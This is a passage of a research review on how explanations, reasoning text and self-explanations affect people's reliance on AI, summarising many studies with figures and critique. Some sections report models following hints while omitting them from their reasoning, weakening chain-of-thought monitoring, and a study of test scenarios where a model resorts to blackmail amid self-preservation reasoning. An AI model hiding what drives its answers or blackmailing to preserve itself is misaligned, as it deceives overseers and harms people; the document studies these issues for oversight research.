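People trusted and preferred the AI more with pictures of similar meals in the proxy task, but with ingredient lists in the decision task. Yet in the decision task, they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the pictures. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that the ingredient lists took more thought, and that people busy with their own decision avoided the effort by following the AI.

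The paper concludes that neither proxy tasks nor ratings predict performance, but the ratings from the decision task were the worst predictor. They favoured the ingredient lists, while the ratings from the proxy task favoured the pictures, which were better for catching mistakes. The two types of explanation tied on proxy task scores, and this also matched the decision task, where overall accuracy did not differ significantly between them. But the proxy task scores did not show the 15-point difference on the AI's mistakes. With only two types of explanation, though, two measures could easily agree or disagree by chance about which is better.

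The way researchers observe people can also change the result. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the pictures, as in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues think having to talk made the participants study the explanations more closely.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found that higher ratings can accompany worse performance. The 136 participants saw an AI's answers to questions about a text, with various explanations. Those who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to score lower. People rated maps made with Integrated Gradients worst but scored highest with them, although scores did not differ significantly between types of explanation. The AI was wrong half the time, so distrusting it helped. With a more accurate AI, the people who trusted it might have scored higher.

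### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People can fail by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting right advice (under-reliance). Overall accuracy counts both errors together. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
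|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 74 |

Explanations raised accuracy by four points here, but only because people accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Over-reliance rose from 50% to 70%. People also became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their d′ fell from 0.67 to 0.51, counting a rejection of wrong advice as a hit and a rejection of right advice as a false alarm. Had the model been right on only 60 questions, explanations would have lowered accuracy from 65 to 63 at the same acceptance rates.

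Researchers count reliance in different ways. In the table, someone who already knew the answer gets credit for accepting correct advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this by asking people for their own answer first and counting only the cases where it differs from the model's.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging a person's reliance on a model by how each case turns out. If the person is right 60% of the time and the model 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the model when unsure, even in the rare case where it is wrong. Fok and Weld call the usual definition of appropriate reliance outcome-graded. They propose a strategy-graded one, under which reliance is appropriate if the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the model's. This is a better standard for judging a person's choices, but researchers can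 apply it only if they know how likely each was to be right given what the person could see, so most experiments use outcomes.

### Explanations against a confidence score

Before 2020, many studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in these studies the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have seemed to help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

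Bansal and colleagues chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to sort beer reviews or book reviews into positive and negative, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and most of them also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews were words highlighted by LIME or phrases chosen by a person, and those for the LSAT were short written arguments.

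On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. With about 100 people per group, the beer data rule out a gain of more than about one percentage point from these highlights. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not significantly raise scores in any of the three tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects on beer reviews and LSAT questions, where explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues report in the abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. On book reviews, however, people scored five points higher on the AI's mistakes when they saw an explanation than when they saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues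 suggest that these mistakes were obvious to most people, who may have discovered that the AI was unreliable because they learned their own results after each review.

People's ratings of the AI's help again did not match their performance. On beer reviews, 70% of people found the help useful when a person had chosen the highlighted phrases, compared with 57% when they saw the confidence score alone, but they were not significantly more accurate with the highlights.

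### Eight versions of one explanation

Functional metrics are further removed from decisions than ratings are. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared such metrics with people's reactions to eight versions of Shapley values, the scores that SHAP calculates. To calculate them, SHAP estimates what a model would predict without a certain feature, such as an applicant's income. Most models can't take an input with a missing value, so each version replaces the income with something else. One uses zero, another uses the average income, and others draw incomes from the data in various ways.

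The study recorded 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, of whom only five were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including ones on card payments, loans and maternal health. For each case, reviewers saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, accompanied by a short text. They answered "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

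The metrics included the deletion test, its reverse (an insertion test that puts features back), and sparsity, which measures how concentrated the scores are on a few features. The table shows four of the eight versions. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with no explanation, and clarity with the average explanation.

| What fills the gap | Result on the metrics | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
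|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Best on deletion | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of model outputs | Best on insertion and sparsity | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | Middling | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | Least sparse | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

Reviewers found the versions with the best scores on deletion, insertion and sparsity the most confusing. Across all the cases, no metric was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. No version significantly changed accuracy, but several raised confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may lead people to rely too much on the model.

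The study supports a narrower conclusion than its claim that metrics are "decoupled" from decision utility. The researchers tested whether metrics predicted clarity and confidence, not whether they predicted accuracy. Since no version had a detectable effect on accuracy, there was little difference in accuracy for a metric to predict. The study could also have missed moderate effects. For the version that uses zeros, a 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. If reviewers were right 80% of the time without explanations, that interval would be consistent with accuracy anywhere from 74% to 86% with them.

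The sparsity result is limited because the screen always showed four features, so reviewers could see only part of the difference between a sparse explanation and a dense one. The warning about relying too much on the model is based on reviewers being more confident but no more accurate, rather than on a count of how often they accepted wrong scores.

### Answers from language models

Language models usually justify their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call these supporting details "explanations", but do not assume that they describe how the model reached its answer. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 tasks, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those.

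They then gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with prepared answers from an invented model called Theta. The eight answers covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources also increased acceptance of right answers, though less than explanations did, and they reduced acceptance of wrong ones. People felt more confident in their answers when given either explanations or sources, so measuring confidence alone would not have shown that only sources helped them avoid mistakes.

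Some explanations contradicted themselves. In the first study, for example, a ChatGPT explanation included the claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that both had hosted twice. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about sources because the researchers used contradictions that happened to occur instead of assigning them at random. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the result may not hold for broken or invented links.

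Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which people could read the evidence documents. Explanations did not make them rely more on wrong verdicts, and they often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people a language model's explanation with showing them a probability for each possible answer. Each participant worked on ten visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows a hidden rule and one panel is missing. The AI was wrong on four of the ten. On those four, people who read the explanation rejected the AI's answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probabilities.

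These figures are weaker evidence against explanations than they look, because each group had only 20 people and the percentages represent 13 and 30 successes out of 80. The test across all four groups with AI help gave p = .055, and the paper's current version reports no statistically significant differences. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI systems (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised puzzle network), and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group to get the right number of mistakes. The gap could therefore reflect the puzzles or the kind of mistakes as much as the form of help.

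The same paper reports the opposite result for LSAT questions, with 20 new people in each group and an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Help with LSAT questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
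| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations clearly improved accuracy and also received the highest ratings, so here ratings and performance agreed. It is less certain that these explanations helped people correct wrong advice, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy. This is probably a copying error, and the statistic fits the differences in accuracy better. Even with the best help, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

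Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best form of help depends on the task. One possible reason they give is that an explanation in words is easier to compare with an argument in words than with a grid of shapes.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, which would explain many of these results. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out, the user has to solve the maze or trust the claim. But if the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a highlighted sentence saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify an answer about his birthplace, if the source is reliable. Highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

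Checking an explanation can often confirm an answer but not refute it. A path that avoids the walls proves that a maze has a way out, but if the path crosses a wall, the maze may still have one.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, the person and the AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public, and the tasks also differed in many other ways.

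*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests the idea more directly by varying how much effort checking takes while keeping the task the same. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. The AI's explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

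Their theory is that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose a correct answer pays v and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 0.8v on average. Checking every answer and correcting the mistakes earns v, minus the effort c, so it is worthwhile when

c < 0.2·v.

Checking is worth up to ten cents of effort when a maze pays 50 cents, but almost none when it pays one cent.

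The results mostly fit the theory. On large mazes, which took a lot of work to solve, the highlighted path made people accept fewer wrong answers. It made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted one for medium mazes. When the explanation was a written list of steps ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a maze was worth 50 cents than when it was worth one cent. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

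These experiments are good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make a model's mistakes easy to find. They don't show how often explanations can do this. In most tasks researchers have used, such as predicting reoffending or income, no explanation can prove the answer, because the outcome depends partly on information that neither the person nor the model has.

How an explanation is presented also affects how easily people can check an answer. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked people to accept or reject answers to factual questions, each with a supporting passage from Wikipedia. People earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. When a voice read the evidence aloud, one sentence worked best and helped more than a confidence score. On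 a screen, a longer passage worked better. Someone who tested explanations only on a screen could therefore choose the wrong one for a voice assistant. The evidence also misled some people into accepting wrong answers.

The idea that explanations help when they are easy to check fits other results in hindsight. People can compare pictures of meals at a glance, and a clickable source makes a factual claim easier to check. But it is easy to call an explanation checkable after finding that it helped. Researchers could avoid this by first measuring how long people take to check each type of explanation, then predicting which will help.

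### When the answer is right and the reason is arbitrary

Suppose the X-ray network that relies on a hospital tag correctly answers "child". A faithful saliency map highlights the tag, but a radiologist still has to examine the bones to verify the answer. Fok and Weld point out that in such cases the user may wrongly reject a correct answer. Even a user who avoids that mistake saves no time.

An unfaithful explanation might help her more. If it pointed to the gaps near the ends of the finger bones, which close when a child stops growing, she could confirm the answer in seconds. Fok and Weld accept this and argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. But the explanation would also hide the network's dependence on the tag, and she would have more reason to trust the network after each correct answer.

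The effect on measured performance can be large. Suppose the network is right on 95% of X-rays at this hospital because of the tags, and the radiologist is right on 85% without help. If the map makes her ignore the network, she makes ten more errors in every 100 cases than if she had followed it. A study at this hospital would show under-reliance and harm from the map. At a hospital without tags, where the network might be right only 60% of the time, the same distrust would prevent 25 errors in every 100 cases.

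Strategy-graded reliance works better here than outcome-graded reliance. Under it, she should follow the network at the first hospital but not at the second. To do so, she has to know that the network's accuracy depends on the tag. She can learn this from a faithful explanation, even though the explanation verifies nothing about the patient in front of her.

The verification argument therefore applies to decisions about individual cases, not about models. Fok and Weld set this limit themselves and add that faithful explanations may well help people debug a model or predict whether it will work elsewhere. The supporting experiments cannot settle that question, because in the mazes every right answer came with a correct path, and González and colleagues removed questions where the answer was right but the evidence did not support it.

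A maze experiment could include the missing case by sometimes showing the right exit with a path that goes through a wall. A careful participant would notice the illegal path, solve the maze herself and find that the AI's answer was right. She would earn the same score as someone who accepted the answer without checking, but take longer. To find out whether she had learned anything about the AI, the researchers would have to ask whether she would trust it with new mazes.

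## Reading a language model's reasoning text

Many language models write out their steps before they answer. This text can leave out things that influenced the answer, but readers may take it as an account of how the model reached that answer because it reads like a person thinking aloud. Some researchers have measured these omissions, and others have tested what people can learn from reading the text.

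### Working notes that look like an explanation

Reasoning text, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Models solve many problems more accurately when they write it, and developers now build "reasoning models" that do so by default. Given a simple arithmetic problem, a model may restate the problem, write a plan, multiply, note that it may have misread something and check the result.

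A model writes one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, it runs a large calculation on the question and everything it has written so far. The text carries results from one calculation to the next but doesn't show the calculations themselves. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore argues that reasoning text doesn't faithfully explain these calculations, even though it helps to produce the answer and people can sometimes read it as a series of logical steps.

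The model can also read the question again at every step. If the question contains a clue to the expected answer, the model can take the answer from there and still write an argument for it. Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't discourage this.

Suppose someone asks a model a multiple-choice question about medicine and adds that a professor favours answer A. The model writes a tidy argument for A, then answers A. A reader of this text could be trying to settle any of three questions:

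- **Is the argument valid?** A doctor can judge this from the text and a textbook, whoever or whatever wrote it.
- **Did the argument produce the answer?** If the model would have answered B without the professor's opinion, the text leaves out something important, however good the argument is.
- **Would the model reason this way again?** Since chance affects the choice of words, a second run may contain a different argument or a different answer.

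### Hints that the text leaves out

To test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer, researchers often ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint towards a different answer, and examine the cases in which the model switches answers. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biased prompts can distort reasoning text with no mention of the bias in that text. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that newer models, trained to reason at length, also often followed a hint with no mention of it in their reasoning text.

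*CRoS* (2026) gives the example of a number-sequence puzzle. All seven models in the comparison first gave the right answer, 1, then switched to 0 after a hint. Models trained in the usual ways often wrote plausible reasoning for a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The model trained with the paper's own method worked out the right answer, then wrote that the hint suggested a different one.

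In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, Redwood Research repeated Anthropic's test on 30 models. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a piece of leaked grading code. Every model still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often but rarely acknowledged them. However, Redwood could read only a summary of the reasoning text for these and other recent closed models.

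All 30 models acknowledged hints less often when the hinted answer was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. Each model's own figure is rough because it rests on few questions, but the direction was the same for every model. The reasoning text is therefore least informative about right answers reached for bad reasons.

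These measurements depend on the judge. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the metadata gave the answer as B, "so I should align with that", but also worked through a full legal argument for B. One language model judged this text faithful, but another did not, on the grounds that the argument would have led to B anyway. On the same texts, an older judge found much less faithfulness than a newer one. The researchers also could not reproduce Anthropic's 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1.

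Mentioning a clue also differs from admitting its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. They then checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Their main measure is

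unrecorded adoption = F · (1 − R),

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and R is the share of those answers whose text records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the text records the decision in 40% of those cases, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Every model recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, such as a search through emails, than when it was in the user's message. The size of this gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77. Gema and colleagues note that even a recorded decision doesn't prove that the text caused the answer.

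People who read only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning text referred to the hint but the answer didn't. Both referred to it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The study identified these references by searching for keywords, so some may be passing mentions.

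Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed greater difficulty monitoring their newest models through reasoning text.

### Which sentences the model used

A reasoning text can mention every important influence and still mislead readers about how the model got from one step to the next. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence a later one depends on.

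They define causal dependence by deletion. Take a reasoning text, remove one sentence, and have the model write a later sentence again. If the new version means something different, the later sentence depended on the one removed. In symbols, sentence sₜ depends on sentence sᵢ if and only if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ), for i < t − 1.

Here q is the question, M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. The condition i < t − 1 leaves out the sentence just before the target, because the model will write that sentence again if it is removed. Levy and colleagues made the models always output the most probable next word, so random variation could not cause a difference.

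One of their examples asks how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants choose from four earlier sentences:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about first understanding the components

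The right answer is C. Without that sentence, the model continues with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. B contains the number, but the model doesn't need B because the number is also in the question.

For the full test, Levy and colleagues took reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school maths problems. Another language model scored how similar each rewritten sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale, and the researchers used only clear cases, which scored at most 2 or at least 8. They made 50 questions, each with one sentence that influenced the target and three that didn't. Participants also saw how the target would begin if the influential sentence were missing.

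The 80 participants had degrees and spoke English as their first language. On average, they got 29.0% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A technical background didn't help, and neither did spending longer on a question.

The average combines people's 37.8% accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's texts with their 20.9% accuracy on Qwen-3's, which is clearly worse than guessing. Their ideas about how Qwen-3's text worked therefore led them to wrong options. Each model supplied only about half of the 50 questions, so the difference may come from those questions rather than from the models in general.

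Pooling people's answers helped a little. At least half the participants chose the same option on 25 questions, and that option was right 40% of the time. The paper's abstract gives 42% for these questions, but this must be a mistake, because no whole number of right answers out of 25 makes 42%. The most common answer to each of the 50 questions was also right 40% of the time, or on 20 questions. Guessing would get 20 or more right only about 1.4% of the time, so the group as a whole did pick up something about how the models used the text.

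### What deleting a sentence measures

Levy and colleagues print four questions from this test on which at least half the participants chose the same wrong option. In two of them, the right answer is a sentence with no mathematical content. In one of these two, the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the right answer is "Okay, let's see." Without that opening, the model went on to state the total cost. Deleting the phrase may have changed only the style or order of the text, not the reasoning.

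Such sentences do sometimes affect the reasoning that follows. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had models continue their reasoning many times from each point in a text, and found that sentences that organise the work had more influence than individual calculations. "Let me break this down step by step" may therefore shape what comes next, though this seems less likely for "Okay, let's see."

Always choosing the most probable word can also exaggerate small effects. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of writing one sentence and a 49% chance of writing another. If deleting a phrase reverses these figures, the test records that the output depends on the phrase, although in normal use the model would write each sentence about half the time with or without the phrase. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that editing a model's text by hand had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks, and recommends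 sampling many continuations that the model writes itself.

Deletion can miss influences as well. If two sentences contain the same fact, removing only one of them changes nothing. The greedy method tested in the LIME paper had the same problem when it deleted single words. This probably happens often in easy maths problems, where the model keeps restating a question that is still in its input. Both models solved all 15 problems, and the test recorded whether the next sentence changed, not whether the final answer did. On harder problems, a model may rely more on the results it has written down, and readers might follow its reasoning better. Levy and colleagues expect the same findings elsewhere but have not tested this.

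Finally, each question has one answer that counts as correct. The target may also depend on sentences that weren't among the options, and participants got no credit for understanding those. Levy and colleagues argue that this format makes the test easier, because naming one dependency takes less understanding than finding them all.

These objections don't apply to every question. In a problem about sheep, the target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four. Most participants thought it depended on an early sentence giving the ratio between two cities, but the influential sentence was "Seattle has 20 sheep." A careful reader could have worked this out, because the text repeats the ratio just before the target.

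The study is good evidence that people can't reliably trace a model's steps by reading its text. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could notice a model relying on something irrelevant. To notice this, a reader needs to know whether the professor's opinion changed the answer, not which introductory phrase led to the next sentence.

### Finding planted errors in six formats

People may be better at judging whether an argument is valid, because they can compare it with the problem. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this using text that GPT-5 wrote in six formats. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or looking up facts, and GPT-5 had solved each one correctly in every format.

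The researchers then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the texts. Each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without. For each format, they named the faulty step, answered that there was no error, or said they couldn't tell. They rated their trust and identified important steps on other problems. At the end, they chose the format that had helped them most overall.

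| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |
| Plain step-by-step text | 11 | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
| Majority answer from five texts | 0 | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |
| Plan first, then solution | 13 | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Series of sub-questions | 11 | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
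| Reusable template | 7 | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |

(The other five participants saw no difference between formats.)

Plain text did best in both error columns, while the most popular format, which included a plan, did much worse. Lim and colleagues conclude that a format's popularity is a poor guide to how well it supports checking. The raw counts support some parts of this better than others.

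People raised two false alarms with plain text and five with plan-first text, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time. They noticed that something was wrong in 22 of 24 faulty plain texts and 23 of 24 faulty plan-first texts. These hits and false alarms give a d′ of about 2.8 for plain text and 2.6 for plan-first text, so people could tell faulty texts from sound ones almost equally well in either format.

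The clear difference between plain and plan-first texts is in how often people located the error. The table counts only people who named a step, but across all 24 judgments of faulty texts in each format, people found the right step 21 times in plain texts and 12 times in plan-first texts. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the particular errors might. The faulty texts in these two formats came from six problems, so about four people judged each text, and two or three confusing errors could account for most of the misses. None of the 12 people who located an error in a plan-first text classified it as the researchers had, compared with 10 of 21 for plain text. Perhaps the errors planted in the plan-first texts were harder to identify.

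People's preferences were also less misguided than the main result suggests. Plan-first text won the overall vote by only two votes. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose sub-questions (13 votes) and plain text (10), the two formats in which they had located the most errors. People answered more accurately when asked specifically about checking than when asked generally about helpfulness.

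Lim and colleagues recruited people through announcements in the principal investigator's classes, so the participants were probably younger and more used to technical material than most users. Thirteen of the 64 people who started didn't finish. The study used only 27 problems and one model, and the formats differed in length and wording as well as structure. Its results are a good reason to compare formats by how well people find errors in them, but not yet to prefer any particular format.

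A planted error also tests only whether participants can judge the validity of the written argument. The researchers added the error after GPT-5 had written the text, so it could not have caused GPT-5's answer. Participants who found the error therefore learned nothing about how GPT-5 reached that answer.

### Text designed for readers

Developers could instead ask the model to write its reasoning for people to read. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model divide its solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a result. Users could click on a step to see which other steps it relied on, or correct a step and have the model redo the rest.

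In the experiment, 80 people each checked two correct and two wrong answers to school maths problems. About half saw the new format and the others saw ordinary step-by-step text.

| Measure | New format | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 | 24 of 43 |
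| Success in correcting recognised mistakes | 36% | 60% |

The differences in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant in one-sided tests for improvement. People's actual performance was, if anything, worse with the new format. The differences in judgement and correction were not statistically significant, and by a rough calculation the difference in recognising mistakes narrowly misses significance too. The study therefore doesn't show that the format did harm, but there is no evidence in it that the format helped people check answers.

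Length may be part of the reason, as Schröppel suggests. Self-contained steps repeat their context, and the new texts were about three times as long as ordinary ones. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had to diagnose errors in reasoning text complained that it was long and repetitive. They also struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some looked at the plan first, while others went straight to the key assumptions. Several fell back on a web search or what they already knew.

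People have some ability to judge arguments. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* reports an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines with the help of AI-written explanations. Participants found logically invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the effect of deceptive ones. But deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones overall. A logically valid argument can start from a false premise, which a reader who checks only the logic will miss.

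### Whether the model would reason the same way again

Reading one text carefully can't show how the model usually reasons, because the text is one sample from many that the model could have written. *Thought Branches* therefore generates new continuations from chosen points in a text and compares the outcomes. The paper applies this method to test scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation in these texts had little causal effect on whether the model went on to blackmail anyone, even though a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

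The same paper found that a hint the model never mentions can influence its reasoning text. The influence builds up gradually and persists even if the researchers remove the hint partway through. A reader may not find any single bad sentence, because each step looks reasonable and only the overall direction is wrong.

Repeated runs can reveal an influence that a single reasoning text omits. Someone who suspects that the professor's opinion influenced the medical answer could ask the question 20 times with the opinion and 20 times without it. If the model answers A in 16 of the runs with the opinion and 5 of the runs without it, the opinion affects the answer, whether or not any of the 40 texts mentions it. Reading the texts would still show how the model tends to argue for A and whether those arguments are valid.

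As with the X-ray network, an argument that proves correct when checked may be enough for a single decision but not for judging the model. Levy et al., Lim et al. and Schröppel et al. each tested whether people could trace or check a text in front of them. None of them asked participants whether the model was sensible or arbitrary, so their studies provide no hit or false-alarm rates for that judgement.

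## Whether a language model's account of itself predicts its behaviour

Asking a language model the same question 40 times can reveal what influences its answer, but few users will do that. They are more likely to ask the model why it gave the answer. The model's statement of its reasons is called a self-explanation. Several studies have tested whether self-explanations help predict what the model will do next, mostly using other language models instead of people to make the predictions.

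### From eagles to penguins

If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) built a four-step test on this idea, the first to apply counterfactual simulation to free-text explanations.

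1. A model answers a question and gives its reason.
2. Another language model writes changed versions of the question.
3. A predictor reads the original question, the answer and the reason, then infers the model's answer to each changed question, or decides that the reason doesn't settle it.
4. The researchers put the changed questions to the model and compare.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it led to the wrong prediction.

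Chen and colleagues call their main measure precision:

precision = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)].

C is the set of changed questions that the predictor can answer from the model's reason, h(x′) is the predictor's answer to question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. If the predictor can answer six of ten changed questions and the model gives the predicted answer to five of them, precision is 83%. A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in C differ more from each other, because a reason that applies only to near copies of the original question reveals little.

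Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on questions with two possible answers. More plausible explanations were not more precise, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations better guides to behaviour. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that the test can detect a bad explanation. But 80% is hard to interpret, because nobody made the same predictions without the explanations. Later studies therefore collect predictions both without and with the explanation.

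### Seven ways to change a question

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) used this two-step design with both people and models. Twenty-eight student volunteers worked with 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. Each question had seven changed versions. Language models wrote three freely, and the researchers made the other four by fixed methods. The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answer.

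| Change to the question | Example of a changed question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewriting by a language model | (varies) | 53% | 53% |
| Premise reversed | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
| Facts added | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? | 76% | 80% |
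| Quantity word replaced | Do some birds fly? | 82% | 84% |
| All | | 61% | 63% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. The paper reports this as an improvement but gives no margin of error. Participants also answered the same questions twice, so a second look may have helped as much as the explanation. Their confidence rose far more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

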